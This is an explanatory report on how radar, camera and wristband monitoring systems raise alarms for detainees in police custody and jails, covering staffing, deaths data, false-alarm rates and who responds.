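# Who acts on an AI alarm in police custody, and when

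## Police custody, its staff and the alarms they receive

Police custody is the detention of a person at a police station, usually after an arrest and while officers decide whether to charge, bail or release them. In England and Wales, most of it takes place in custody suites, which are secure blocks of cells with a booking-in desk at the front. The police are responsible for the safety of everyone they detain there. They usually check on detainees by walking to the cell at set intervals and either looking in or waking the person to get a response. Some police forces and jails now supplement these visits with radar sensors, cameras or wristbands, using software that raises an alarm when a detainee seems to be in danger. Some forces have also used software that estimates how risky it would be to release a suspect. Who acts on these alarms and estimates depends on how a custody suite works.

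The Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) reports 938,050 detentions that year across 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales. Children accounted for 6% of these detentions.

### The suite and its staff

The custody officer runs the suite. The College of Policing's *Custody management and planning*, part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, requires the custody officer to be at least a sergeant, with limited exceptions, and makes that officer personally responsible for running the suite safely and lawfully. The custody officer also decides whether to accept an arrested person, and almost always does, whatever state the person arrives in. Kent, Kemp and Bevan (2026), in *Children in Police Custody*, whose data also cover adults, found that custody officers in five forces refused detention for 0.41% of adults in 2022/23.

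Detention staff make most of the cell visits. They also bring meals, watch camera screens and sit with detainees who need constant supervision. They may be police officers, civilian employees of the force or employees of a private contractor, and their legal powers differ from force to force. The custody officer may delegate tasks to them but must first be satisfied that they are competent. The College of Policing wants all staff to know basic life support and at least one trained first-aider to be on duty at all times. It acknowledges that some contracted staff may lack adequate first-aid training, in which case they must report an urgent need to the custody officer. The first person to reach a cell may therefore not be the best person to treat the detainee.

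Healthcare professionals (nurses, paramedics or doctors) assess and treat detainees and advise the custody officer. Under the guidance, they should be available when required, so a nurse may be in another building. Inspectors are even further away and seldom open the cell door themselves, but they provide authority and a second opinion. At about 6, 15 and 24 hours, they review whether detention is still necessary. The code of practice on detention, *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), allows the reviewing officer to see and hear the detainee from elsewhere by video link.

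The number of these staff on shift varies. The College of Policing states that there is no standard model for staffing levels and leaves each force to set its own based on demand, geography and the layout of the building. In Northern Ireland, where separate legislation applies, *Police Custody* (2025), a follow-up review by Criminal Justice Inspection Northern Ireland, reported a shortage of civilian detention officers. Police officers filled the gaps, either on overtime or by being taken from local policing teams. These officers varied in experience and in the duties they could perform. An alarm procedure written for a full, settled team would not match the staff on such a shift.

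### How police cells differ from jails and prisons

A prison holds people whom a court has sentenced or sent to await trial. An American jail takes people straight from arrest, as a police station does, but may keep them for weeks or months. It also holds people serving short sentences. A secure mental health ward, run by nurses, detains patients for treatment. Much of the research on alarms comes from jails and wards, so these differences matter when applying it to police custody.

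The plainest difference between a custody suite and a ward is how long staff have to get to know a person. Ward staff have weeks, while custody staff have one night, often with a change of shift during it. In the four forces that could supply the figure, Kent and colleagues found that adults spent an average of 14 hours and 12 minutes in detention, and adults whom the police had identified as vulnerable spent 17 hours and 24 minutes. Overnight detention, which the Home Office defines as at least four hours in custody with some part of the stay between midnight and 8am, applied to 70.3% of adults.

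The custody suite also starts with very little information. The custody officer relies on a set of questions, a check of the Police National Computer and whatever the arresting officer noticed. Of the people detained in the year to March 2025, 79% were detained only once that year, so the suite may have no recent record of them. Recorded warnings are worryingly common. Among adults in the study by Kent and colleagues, 44.3% had a warning flag for mental health and 28.6% for self-harm. The study also found that recording was very inconsistent between forces, so these percentages are a rough guide. The figure for drugs and alcohol, 19.5%, is based largely on drug warnings and gives little idea of how many people arrive drunk.

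Intoxication makes the other problems worse. A drunk person may be unable to answer the booking-in questions, and someone who has swallowed drugs has a reason to lie about it. From the corridor, a detainee sleeping off drink can look the same as one who is losing consciousness, which is why the law requires staff to rouse intoxicated detainees every half hour. Most of these problems occur when healthcare cover may be remote and the suite has few spare staff.

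The pattern of deaths also differs between prisons and police custody. Mondaq's *Deaths In State Detention* cites Ministry of Justice data showing 352 deaths in prison custody in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, of which 67 were self-inflicted. The Justice Gap's *A prisoner took their own life every five days*, drawing on the prisons ombudsman's annual report, says that 11% of the prisoners who took their own lives did so within 48 hours of entering the system through a reception prison. Most people leave a police cell well before 48 hours have passed. In police custody suites, the more usual danger is a medical emergency caused by drink, drugs, withdrawal or untreated illness.

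### Deaths in or following police custody

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates the most serious incidents involving the police in England and Wales and publishes the count of deaths each summer. According to its *Deaths in or following police custody*, 27 people died in the year to 31 March 2026, up from 18 the year before. This was the joint third highest figure since the series began in 2004/05, against an average of 20, but with numbers this small, a rise of nine in one year is weak evidence of a trend.

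A sensor in a cell could not have helped 11 of the 27 people in this category. Nine fell ill at the scene of arrest, one fell ill in a police vehicle on the way to custody, and one woman died after officers had taken her home. The other 16 became ill, or staff found them unwell, in police custody. Six of them died in a cell, twice as many as in the previous year. Nine died after going to hospital, and one died in an ambulance in the custody suite's car park. The IOPC linked 22 of the 27 people to alcohol or drugs and recorded mental health concerns for 18. Nobody died after an apparent suicide attempt in a custody suite.

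The IOPC's outlines of the 16 cases show how staff learned that something was wrong. In nine cases, someone found the person already unresponsive or lying face down. One detention officer was on a routine half-hourly visit; other staff were bringing food. Staff became concerned about a drunk man five minutes after a routine check, went back in and found him unresponsive. In another suite, officers left a man in a holding cell and found him unresponsive about five minutes later. The case for an alarm rests on the much longer gaps between half-hourly visits.

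The outlines do not show how many of the nine an alarm would have saved. Some of these people may have been beyond help by the time their breathing changed. Pathologists' findings were available for only 10 of the 27 deaths when the IOPC published. In several cases the trouble began earlier and was evident. One woman vomited repeatedly during withdrawal over two days in two custody suites, while healthcare professionals treated her. One man asked twice to see a healthcare professional, who gave advice but did not attend. In other cases the danger was hidden. A man told officers that he had nothing in his mouth, and doctors later found empty snap bags in his stomach. Another passed a roadside breath test and a search, and died of cocaine toxicity.

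A separate and larger group dies after leaving custody. The IOPC's *Apparent suicides following police custody* counts 67 such deaths in 2025/26, up from 61. Most happen within two days of release, according to *Guidance on preventing suicides in and following police custody* (2025), which the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody (IAPDC) produced jointly with police chiefs, through their national council (the NPCC), and the College of Policing. Preventing these deaths depends on what staff learn about a person before release, and a cell alarm has no bearing on them.

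### Alarms and risk scores

An alarm is a message that a detainee may need attention now. It concerns the detainee's physical state and calls for action within minutes, and anyone who opens the cell door can usually find out quickly whether it was right. A risk score is a software estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, cause harm or miss court over the following months or years. It informs a decision about whether to detain the person, release them or send them to a programme instead of prosecuting them. Nobody can check the score at the time, and if the police or a court keep the person locked up, nobody will ever find out what they would have done if released.

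If staff stop to weigh up reasons before responding to an alarm, the person in the cell may die. A risk score needs more time, because an officer who acts on it within seconds, without reading the file or hearing from the solicitor, has skipped most of what makes the decision lawful and fair.

Both differ from the risk assessment that every detainee goes through on arrival, a structured set of questions about illness, self-harm, drugs and danger to others. The custody officer uses the answers to decide how closely to watch the detainee. The NPCC and IAPDC warn against relying too heavily on formal tools of this kind, because suicidal thoughts can shift in minutes.

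### False alarms, missed events and the human in the loop

A monitoring system can raise a false alarm when the detainee is in no danger, or it can miss an event, so that a real emergency produces no alarm. A false alarm makes staff walk to the cell unnecessarily and may wake the detainee. If the system misses an event, the detainee may die, and staff may not find out until their next visit. Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, because a more sensitive setting detects more emergencies but also raises more false alarms, for example when a detainee is lying very still.

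The trade-off is harder because emergencies are rare. The 16 deaths in 2025/26 amount to roughly one for every 59,000 detentions, based on the previous year's number of detentions. That figure leaves out emergencies that staff reversed, so the true rate of emergencies is higher, but it is still low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one detainee in 5,000 stops breathing, and that the sensor catches it but also raises a false alarm in one detention out of every 100. Over 5,000 detentions, staff would answer 51 alarms, of which one would be real. The share of alarms that are real emergencies, known as the positive predictive value, would be about 2%, even though the sensor missed nothing.

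"Human in the loop" means that nothing is done about a system's output until a person decides what to do. The alternative is a system that acts unless a person stops it, for example by paging every officer in the building or calling an ambulance if nobody cancels the alarm within a minute. Keeping a human in the loop is often treated as the cautious choice. That is broadly right for risk scores, because a score the officer does nothing with changes nobody's liberty. But if an alarm sounds while the only person in the loop is busy at the desk, a detainee who has collapsed gets no help. The drawback of automatic action is false alarms, since a system that is wrong 50 times out of 51 would call many ambulances unnecessarily.

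### One alarm on a night shift

This case is invented. It is 3.10 on a Saturday morning and 14 cells are occupied. The custody officer is at the desk, booking in a man who is handcuffed and shouting. One detention officer sits at an open cell door, within arm's reach of a woman who tried to strangle herself at midnight, and is not allowed to leave her. The other detention officer is handing out water at the far end of the second corridor. The nurse covers two suites and is at the other one, twenty minutes away. In cell 9, a man who came in drunk is asleep under a blanket. Staff roused him at 2.55 and will rouse him again at 3.25. An alarm sounds at the desk because the sensor in cell 9 can no longer detect breathing.

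Someone needs to check the cell, but no one is free. The custody officer has heard the alarm, but going would mean leaving an unsearched man with the two constables who arrested him. The detention officer with the water is closer to the cell but may have heard nothing. Checking the camera is quick, but it shows a blanket, and a man who has stopped breathing under a blanket looks much like one who is asleep. Waiting for the 3.25 visit does no harm if the alarm is false, but if it is real, the man in the cell goes without help for fifteen minutes.

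Suppose the detention officer runs to the cell. If the man does not respond, the decision is easy, because *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* requires staff to call the nearest healthcare professional or an ambulance immediately when the need appears urgent. The decision is harder if he groans, swears and rolls over, because he may simply be drunk. The detention officer has seen him, but the custody officer, who has not, sets his level of observation. One of them must decide whether to ring the nurse and whether the next visit can still wait until 3.25.

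Someone then has to record what happened. Code C requires every computer entry in the custody record to include the time and the operator's identification, and it excludes audio and video recordings from that record. With those details, the entry "Alarm, cell 9, all in order" would meet the requirement, but the next shift could not tell from it whether anyone opened the door or whether the man spoke.

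Investigators examine entries of this kind after a death. In Croydon, a man on half-hourly checks died at around 1.30 one August morning after staff found him unresponsive in his cell. The IOPC examined his custody record alongside CCTV from the suite and officers' body-worn video. It is investigating a detention officer over as yet unproven allegations that the officer missed a scheduled check and logged it as done.

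## How monitoring systems detect an emergency and how often they raise an alarm

The sensor in cell 9 raised its alarm because it could no longer detect breathing. The designers of such a system choose a physical signal, such as the movement of the chest or the colour of the skin, and write software that uses it to estimate what the person's body is doing. They then set a threshold (the reading that counts as abnormal) and a waiting time (how long the reading must stay abnormal before the system alerts staff). Custody suites and jails use four main kinds of sensor, and each misses some emergencies.

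### Radar

A radar unit on the wall or ceiling of a cell sends out weak radio signals and measures the echoes. Breathing moves the chest slightly and the heartbeat moves it even less, but both change the echoes. Radar's main advantage in a cell is that its signals pass through clothing and blankets, so it works even when someone sleeps with a blanket over their head.

The fullest public account of the alarm logic is 15 years old. *Unobtrusive Suicide Warning System* (Ashe, Ganesh and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype that General Electric built for American prisons by modifying a radar motion detector from a home security system. Filters separate movements at the pace of breathing (roughly 12 to 42 a minute) from those at the pace of a heartbeat (60 to 120 a minute) and from quicker movements of the body. The software sorts the readings into three states. "Motion" means the person is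 moving too much for the radar to measure heartbeat or breathing, which the engineers took as a sign that things were generally fine. "Still" means the radar can measure both, and the software checks whether the rates are normal. "Concern" means the radar detects no breathing, or no sign of life at all, as in an empty cell.

These states raise or lower a counter, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 45. The counter rises by one for every second of concern, and for every second in which a still person's heart or breathing rate is abnormal or unreadable. It falls by one for every second of movement or normal readings. Because it falls by only one at a time, one twitch from an unconscious person does not reset it to zero.

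The engineers needed the wait before an alarm largely because of sleep apnoea, a condition in which a sleeper repeatedly stops breathing for between ten seconds and several minutes. Ashe and colleagues suggested lowering the system's sensitivity for people with apnoea, and acknowledged that it would then take longer to raise an alarm in a real emergency. But a custody officer who met a detainee an hour ago will seldom know whether that person has apnoea.

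The prototype detected every simulated emergency, but the tests were undemanding. Twenty volunteers in a laboratory and ten corrections staff in a Maryland prison cell sat, lay, moved about and held their breath during three-minute recordings. In the prison, the software wrongly classed 109 of 570 ten-second periods of stillness (19%) as "concern". Many of these errors occurred when people lay on their backs, because their shallow breathing was hard to detect from the radar's position. A few such errors would not necessarily trigger an alarm, but people in custody often lie still on their backs for hours at night.

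Movement can hide an emergency. Under General Electric's rules, a detainee having a seizure would count as healthy because they were moving. Current products also depend on the person being still. The XK300, a radar made by Xandar Kardian, measures heart and breathing rates in people with "very little or no movement", according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents republished by the consultancy Innolitics. Its stated range is 60 to 120 heartbeats and 6 to 55 breaths a minute, but a healthy sleeper's heart often beats fewer than 60 times a minute.

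Corrections1's *Inmate health monitoring advance helps stop emergencies faster*, an article paid for by the XK300's American reseller, acknowledges that the radar cannot detect a drug overdose until it affects breathing or consciousness. A detainee who has swallowed a packet of cocaine gives normal readings until the packet leaks.

Other movement in or near a cell may keep an alarm from sounding when a detainee stops moving. British police were trying an earlier product, Life Signs Monitoring, about 25 years ago. In Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament, a minister put the cost of equipping 20 cells at Melksham in Wiltshire at about £55,700, excluding cabling and enclosures. Home Office scientists later tested the system in police cells. Their report, *Life Signs Monitoring system tested in police stations and custody cells* (2014), found that curtains, fans, running water and flying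 insects could mask the end of a prisoner's movement, as could some larger objects moving outside the cell. The scientists considered regular checks and properly monitored CCTV far more useful for preventing suicide, because these can give warning before an attempt.

The Home Office tests used old equipment, so they do not prove that current radars fail in the same way. Radar performance also depends on the building. In the Maryland prison, the cell kept outside movement from reaching the radar, and the software recognised an empty cell every time. But any system that treats movement as a sign of life has to distinguish the detainee's movement from other movement.

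### Cameras that estimate pulse and breathing

Oxevision, made by the British company Oxehealth, uses an infrared camera in the room to track pulse and breathing. Blood flow from each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin too slightly for the human eye to see, but the software can detect the change by tracking the brightness of pixels on a patch of exposed skin. It estimates breathing from the movement of the chest. Devon and Cornwall Police put Oxevision in custody cells after a two-year trial at three stations, and were expanding to 18 cameras when The Post, a local newspaper, reported on it.

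The FDA reviewed the pulse and breathing software in 2021, and Innolitics' *Oxehealth Vital Signs* gives the text of the review. Oxehealth tested the software on 60 adults against a standard device attached to the body. Its readings were close, with a typical error of 1.8 heartbeats or 1.2 breaths a minute, but it often produced no reading. Even when the person was still and the necessary skin was visible, only 58% of attempts produced a pulse and 73% a breathing rate. Oxehealth designed the study as a worst case, attempting readings at fixed times whatever the person was doing, so a sleeping detainee may be easier to read. The study included nobody with a raised pulse, and the FDA warned that accuracy may fall above 110 beats a minute. Detainees who are frightened, withdrawing from alcohol or on stimulants can easily exceed that.

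The Post's article claims that the system works through thick bedding and even when someone hides under a blanket. The FDA's stricter conditions require the camera to have a view of the chest's movement to estimate breathing, and of enough bare skin to measure a pulse. A blanket may rise and fall with the breath, but it completely hides the skin needed to measure a pulse.

More basically, unlike a radar, this software takes a reading only when a member of staff requests one. The FDA describes it as a spot check and "not a continuous monitor". It therefore needs no alarm threshold or waiting time, and if a detainee stops breathing between two requests, the measurement alone will not alert anyone. It can replace or supplement a look through the hatch, but it does not monitor the detainee during the half hour between looks.

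Oxevision does raise automatic alarms for other events. *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (2023), which had two Oxehealth employees among its four authors, describes alarms on English mental health wards that told staff when a patient had spent a long time in the bathroom or a doorway, or when several people were in one bedroom. In one incident, the alarm sounded after a patient had been in the bathroom for five minutes. Staff could see only blurred video when answering an alarm, but up to 15 seconds of clear video when requesting a pulse or breathing rate. None of the alarms the study lists would sound for a patient who stopped breathing in bed. The Post, however, describes alerts in police cells for self-harm and serious health problems, so a force needs to check which events trigger an alarm in the version it buys.

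### Wristbands

A wristband can keep measuring while the person wearing it walks about. OverWatch, made by 4Sight Labs, is the product that appears most often in recent reports from American jails. It measures heart rate, blood oxygen, skin temperature and movement. Blood oxygen is useful because it can fall while someone is still breathing, but too slowly or weakly, as in an opioid overdose. According to *Wristwatched*, an account by the US privacy group EPIC, OverWatch succeeded an anti-suicide bracelet that monitored heart rate.

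An alarm goes to staff when a reading crosses a threshold. 4Sight Labs advertises thresholds that customers can change, so two jails with identical wristbands may receive very different numbers of alarms. On its page about alarm design, *Jail Monitoring Technology*, the company says it uses more than five million hours of data from people in custody to set its alarms. The page doesn't give the thresholds or how long a reading must stay past one before the alarm goes off, so a buyer cannot work out how long a person's oxygen could stay low before staff were alerted.

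The wristband protects only people who wear it. Flagler County Buzz reported that staff in Flagler County, Florida, fit one at booking to people who meet certain criteria, such as signs of withdrawal, a raised suicide risk or recent clearance by a hospital. Elsewhere detainees can refuse, and a drunk and angry person may well do so during the first hours in a police station, when the danger is greatest. Wristbands also need charging and a working connection, and 4Sight Labs itself says that low-battery and offline messages add to the alarms staff have to deal with.

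### Video analysis for signs of life

4Sight Labs introduced a different kind of camera software, OptiGuard, in March 2026. It analyses live pictures from cameras already in the cells to check whether someone is there and look for visible signs of life, such as the small movements of breathing, rather than estimating a pulse. If it finds a person but no such signs, it can send staff an alarm. A computer on the jail's own network does the analysis, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (2026).

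Unlike Oxevision's pulse readings, this monitoring is continuous, and it doesn't require anyone's cooperation. But its test is crude, because someone deeply unconscious after an overdose may keep breathing for a while, and the camera counts breathing as a sign of life. Heavy bedding also makes detection difficult, since the camera sees only the surface of the blanket. 4Sight Labs' published descriptions of OptiGuard do not state how long the system waits before raising an alarm.

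In August, 4Sight Labs (2026) extended OptiGuard to cells with up to four people. In shared cells, the software must match each movement to the right person, because one cellmate turning over could otherwise hide another's stillness, much as the fan did in the Home Office tests. The company states that neither OptiGuard nor OverWatch replaces in-person checks. It also advises buyers to ask any supplier what staff should do when there is no valid reading. This question matters for all four kinds of sensor, because a system that treats a lost signal as an emergency will give staff more false alarms, but one that doesn't can leave a detainee unmonitored without anyone knowing.

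### What medical-device clearance covers

Suppliers often advertise that the FDA has cleared or approved their sensor. Clearance usually means that the agency considers a device substantially equivalent, for a stated use, to one already on the American market. Clearance has no legal force in Britain or Canada, although police there may take it as a mark of quality.

The stated use of the XK300 covers adult patients in general hospitals and nursing homes, and collecting data in people's homes. Nothing in the FDA documents extends it to police cells or jails. The FDA summary lists tests of electrical safety, vibration, usability and software, but no trial in detention. Corrections1 calls the XK300 the first commercially available device that the FDA has approved for "such a purpose". However, the clearance rests on the XK300's equivalence to an earlier radar device for measuring heart and breathing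 rates in hospitals, so it was not the first of its kind. The article also gives the radar a range of up to 33 feet (ten metres), while the clearance covers seven metres.

Oxehealth's software is cleared for settings closer to police custody. In February, the FDA (2026) cleared the latest version for single-occupancy rooms in hospitals, general care and "secured environments with professional healthcare oversight". The clearance applies only where rules require a trained professional to check on people periodically, users are trained, and the person monitored is at least 18. The software must not be the only way of checking a person's health. A custody suite with a nurse on site might meet these conditions, but it is less clear whether a suite has professional healthcare oversight when its nurse covers two suites and is twenty minutes away. The clearance covers readings taken on request,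 so it is not evidence of how well the camera would work as an alarm.

In a release, 4Sight Labs, which competes with radar suppliers, stresses that the FDA clearance for radar does not name jails or detention centres. The XK300's documents confirm this. In the same release, the company cites no FDA clearance for its own wristband or camera software and says that neither is intended for diagnosis or treatment.

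### Where police and jails use these systems

Canadian police have adopted radar faster than most. Surrey, in British Columbia, began a pilot in March 2025, installing it in several adult and youth cells in a building that held 3,728 prisoners in 2023. The force paid 36,000 Canadian dollars at the start and pays 1,000 a month for support, according to the Surrey Police Service (2025). It named Regina, Vancouver, Sarnia, Winnipeg and the Saskatchewan division of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) among the forces it was following. Experts criticised the RCMP's plans early on as dehumanising and intrusive, while the RCMP argued that the system would make prisoners safer after a series of deaths (Schneider, 2024, *RCMP’s proposed AI surveillance system for holding cells*).

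Halton police, in Ontario, have used radar alongside regular in-person checks at their central lock-up in Oakville since June 2024, according to INsauga's *New system will monitor health of those detained by Halton police* (2024). Regina police have it in ten cells. Two of these are for young people, so a clearance that covers only adults would not be enough there. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that only detainees whom the police medical team has flagged go into the ten cells. paNOW's *Prince Albert Police Service, Sask. Marshals partner to implement biometric monitoring* (2025) reported that police in Prince Albert, also in Saskatchewan, planned to equip 12 of their 30 cells. Most of these forces therefore still have cells without a sensor, and someone must decide which detainees go in the monitored ones.

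In the United States, the growth has been in jails, mostly in wristbands. The Marshall Project's *Can a Biometric Bracelet Stop People From Dying Behind Bars?* (2025) counted more than 60 jurisdictions that had used 4Sight Labs' technology, including Philadelphia. By September 2026, the company claimed more than 80 agencies in 19 states and 70,000 people monitored. A few weeks earlier, it had claimed more than 55,000 people. These totals come from the company itself, and the figure of some 80 facilities in 20 states for the XK300 comes from its reseller.

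Biometric Update gathered several public contracts, which are firmer evidence. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using 100 wristbands this summer for people in withdrawal, on suicide watch or otherwise medically vulnerable, under a three-year contract for about $740,000. Alameda County, California, agreed in 2025 to pay $747,000 for 100 devices over three years. Both contracts cost roughly $2,500 per wristband per year. Genesee County, Michigan, approved 50 wristbands, and Placer County, California, approved 32. Wearing one is voluntary in Alameda and Ventura counties, but in Ashland County, Ohio, a nurse can require a person at risk to wear one, or restrict them to certain parts of the jail.

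Video analysis is at an earlier stage. Rockwall County, Texas, agreed to a free trial of OptiGuard, due to run until 30 September 2026. Harris County, which includes Houston, issued a request for information in July about AI cameras that might detect medical emergencies in its jail. County officials told ABC News that they were only gathering information from suppliers and had not decided to buy anything (*Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response*, 2026).

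### How many alarms to expect

Rockwall County has also published a count of alarms from its jail, which few users of these systems do. Its press release, published as Blue Ribbon News' *AI-Powered Tools Protecting Detainees in Rockwall County Detention Center* (2026), covers OverWatch from July 2024. In that time, 192 people voluntarily wore a wristband for a total of 48,926 hours, and the system raised 705 critical alarms, or about one for every 69 hours of wear. The county presents this rate as evidence that the alarms are selective.

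The rate of one alarm in 69 hours is for a single wearer. If 20 people wore the wristband round the clock, that would be 480 hours a day, and staff would receive about seven alarms a day. Spread over the 21 months to the release, Rockwall's total hours work out at only about three people wearing a wristband at any one time, and about one alarm a day. A jail that tries out a few wristbands and finds the alarms manageable may receive many more than it expects when it fits wristbands to a whole wing.

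For a custody suite, the number of alarms per detention is more useful. Kent and colleagues found that adults in four English and Welsh forces were detained for an average of 14 hours and 12 minutes. At Rockwall's rate, an adult held that long would have about a one in five chance of setting off an alarm. This estimate is rough because Rockwall's figures come from jail volunteers who wore the device for more than ten days on average, while police receive people at their most drunk and agitated. A different wristband, or the same one with different thresholds, could also easily halve or double the number of alarms.

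### How many of the alarms are real

The Rockwall release does not give the number of emergencies among the 705 alarms. 4Sight Labs tells prospective customers to ask suppliers what percentage of alarms in working facilities reflected a real change in someone's condition, and adds that a supplier who cannot answer has probably not measured it. The page with this advice does not give that percentage for OverWatch.

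That percentage is close to the positive predictive value, the share of alarms set off by a real emergency. The detection rate is a separate measure, the share of emergencies that set off an alarm.

A hypothetical police force detains 10,000 people, five of whom have an emergency in the cell. Its monitoring system detects 90% of emergencies, so on average it raises 4.5 real alarms and misses one emergency in every 20,000 detentions. It also raises 500 false alarms, one for every 20 detentions. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is 4.5 divided by 504.5, or 0.9%. It is this low because 9,995 of the detentions are uneventful and only five involve an emergency. A vendor could still truthfully say that the system detects nine in ten emergencies and raises no alarm in about 95% of uneventful detentions.

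A low false-alarm rate on a specification sheet therefore needs checking, especially what it is a percentage of. In General Electric's laboratory tests, the alarm was wrongly on in 70 of 17,752 one-second readings (0.4%) taken while volunteers were moving or still. At that rate, a single cell would have nearly two minutes of false alarm over an eight-hour night, but the percentage doesn't show whether that would be one long alarm or a dozen short ones.

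Changing the threshold or the waiting time changes both kinds of error. The table compares three settings for the same 10,000 detentions and five emergencies. All the numbers are invented, and the middle row is the example above.

| Setting | Emergencies detected | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, short wait | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
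| Middle | 4.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Strict, long wait | 3.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 5.7% |

The strict setting has by far the best positive predictive value but misses the most emergencies, so a force that judged suppliers on that figure alone would choose the system most likely to leave someone to die. Looking only at detection would be just as unwise. Moving from the middle setting to the sensitive one brings 1,500 more false alarms and detects 0.4 more emergencies, which is 3,750 extra walks to a cell for each extra emergency detected. At three minutes a walk, that is nearly 190 hours of staff time. Saving a life justifies those hours if staff make every walk, but they may not, since people tend to respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. The detection rate in the table does not measure whether staff respond.

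A longer waiting time can also make the alarm come too late in a real emergency, which the table does not show. Doubling General Electric's 45 seconds to 90 would spare staff many alarms from sleepers whose breathing pauses, but it would also delay the alarm by 45 seconds for everyone who really had stopped breathing.

Forces can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold by monitoring only selected detainees, as Regina does. Suppose health staff in the hypothetical force select the 1,000 detainees who seem most at risk, and four of the five emergencies occur among them. At the middle setting, the system would detect 3.6 emergencies and raise about 50 false alarms, 90% fewer than if the force monitored everyone. The positive predictive value would rise from 0.9% to 6.7%, and the force would need far fewer sensors. But it would miss 1.4 emergencies instead of 0.5, most of them among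 people who had seemed well at the desk, like the man who told officers he had nothing in his mouth.

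## How an alarm reaches a person who can open the cell door

A sensor's alarm helps a detainee only if somebody notices it, takes responsibility for answering it, walks to the cell, unlocks the door, works out what is wrong and starts first aid. Somebody also has to call an ambulance. Police forces and jails have published little about how staff carry out these steps when the alarm comes from a radar or a wristband, so the evidence on failures comes mostly from cell buzzers, CCTV and emergency phones, and the evidence on design comes mostly from hospitals.

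### The screen at the desk

In the simplest arrangement, the alarm appears on a screen at the custody desk, perhaps with a sound. Alarms from OverWatch wristbands appear on a dashboard that jail staff monitor round the clock, according to TribLive, a Pittsburgh news outlet quoted in the Abolitionist Law Center's *Lockup lookout* (2026). A large jail can pay people to monitor a dashboard, but a custody suite may have nobody to spare at night.

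The College of Policing's *Detainee care*, part of its guidance for forces, requires staff who watch a detainee continuously by CCTV to record who is watching and why. A force could apply the same rule to alarms by naming in the custody record the one person responsible for the alarm screen at any given time. Otherwise, four people could work within earshot of the screen and each reasonably think that somebody else is responsible for it.

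A signal can also fail before it reaches anyone. IOPC's *Learning the Lessons issue 42*, a collection of police custody cases, describes a woman who never appeared on CCTV because a previous detainee had obscured the camera in her cell. Two healthcare professionals went to her immediately when she had a seizure, so the blocked camera may have made no difference to her death the next day. In another case, staff silenced an abusive man's cell buzzer for 30 minutes. He later made a noose from the elastic in his trousers. The custody officer saw on CCTV that he was lying face down, ran to the cell and removed the noose, and the man regained consciousness. The officer who saw the emergency also dealt with it, so nobody had to pass on a message.

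Most alarms will need a message, preferably sent to a device that staff carry. Allegheny County's *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology* (2026) states that the wristbands use their own radio frequency rather than Bluetooth, so that other wireless systems do not interfere with alarms. Biometric Update reports that Alameda County's wristband system connects with the devices that jail staff already use to record cell checks.

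The wording of the message also matters. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, which deals with American hospitals, lists what a nurse has to do when an alarm sounds in a patient's room. She must work out which patient it concerns and which nurse is responsible, interrupt her own work and walk to the room before she can read the information behind the alarm. A message reading "Cell 9, no breathing detected" would spare custody staff some of that work and distinguish an emergency from a flat battery.

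### Who receives the alarm

In *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request ref* (2023), Devon and Cornwall Police said that it had Oxevision in a number of cells at four of its six custody centres. Custody staff could use the system, and contracted healthcare staff could use it from the medical room in each centre. The force's response did not specify who had to go to the cell. The force had briefed and trained its staff but had no policy available to disclose, because it was reviewing its procedures. The arrangement may have changed since August 2023. Access is also less useful with Oxevision than with a wristband, because somebody has to request each pulse or breathing reading.

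The jail in Genesee County, Michigan, planned for OverWatch to alert corrections and medical staff automatically. In Ashland County, Ohio, alerts also go to both nurses and officers, according to WYSU's *Why jail officials believe a biometric bracelet could save lives* (2026). In Flagler County, Florida, the readings go to the jail's nursing staff, as 99.5 WLOV reported. The same product can therefore fit different procedures, and a force that buys it still has to write its own procedure.

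Sending each alarm to one person makes it clear who should respond. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system*, a hospital study, cites research showing that nurses are more likely to prioritise an alarm when they have primary responsibility for the patient. The hospital's system used the staff rota to send each patient's alarms to their assigned nurse, which also reduced the number of alarms each nurse received. Similarly, when several custody officers are on duty, the College of Policing expects each to know their own duties, and local policy may assign one of them to each detainee.

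But the custody officer is often the person least able to leave the desk. If only one person receives the alarm, a member of the detention staff near the cells is a better choice. That person may also be busy, or may have left the handset on its charger. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* proposes software, including a large language model, that picks a nurse for each alarm based on availability and workload, and tries the next one on its list if the first does not respond. A suite with two detention officers on shift could do the same by agreeing the order in which they are alerted.

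Sending the alarm to several people at once protects against one of them being absent, but it makes each more likely to assume that another will go. A nurse may expect the officer, who is nearer the cell, to look in, while the officer regards an alarm about breathing as a matter for the nurse. The officer's assumption is plausible. *Cuyahoga County Jail Struggles To Implement New CPR Policy* (Hailer, 2026) reported that the jail had changed its staff handbook in January to require officers to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but had told only new recruits. According to the officers' union, most of the others still worked as though their only duty was to call a nurse.

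Sending each alarm to several people also causes more interruptions. In the hypothetical force with 500 false alarms a year, sending each one to four people would cause 2,000 interruptions. Adding recipients does not put more people on shift, and the privacy group EPIC objects that alarms in understaffed jails achieve nothing if nobody is there to respond.

These problems are manageable if everyone who receives the alarm can see who is going. The nearest detention officer might have the duty to go. The custody officer and the nurse would receive the same message, then a second one when the detention officer accepts. They would also know if nobody had accepted.

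### Bypassing the custody officer

A system could also send its warning straight to a doctor or nurse. Cisco's *SenseDistress* describes a project of the same name that the technology company undertook with the Edinburgh start-up Viapontica AI and Police Scotland, with support from the local health board, NHS Lothian. Infrared cameras at the booking-in desk took temperature readings. The developers hoped to add sound recording and CCTV to pick up changes in movement, and software would use all of this to estimate the risk of a health crisis. Cisco stated that the system could itself send the reading to medical professionals for immediate assessment.

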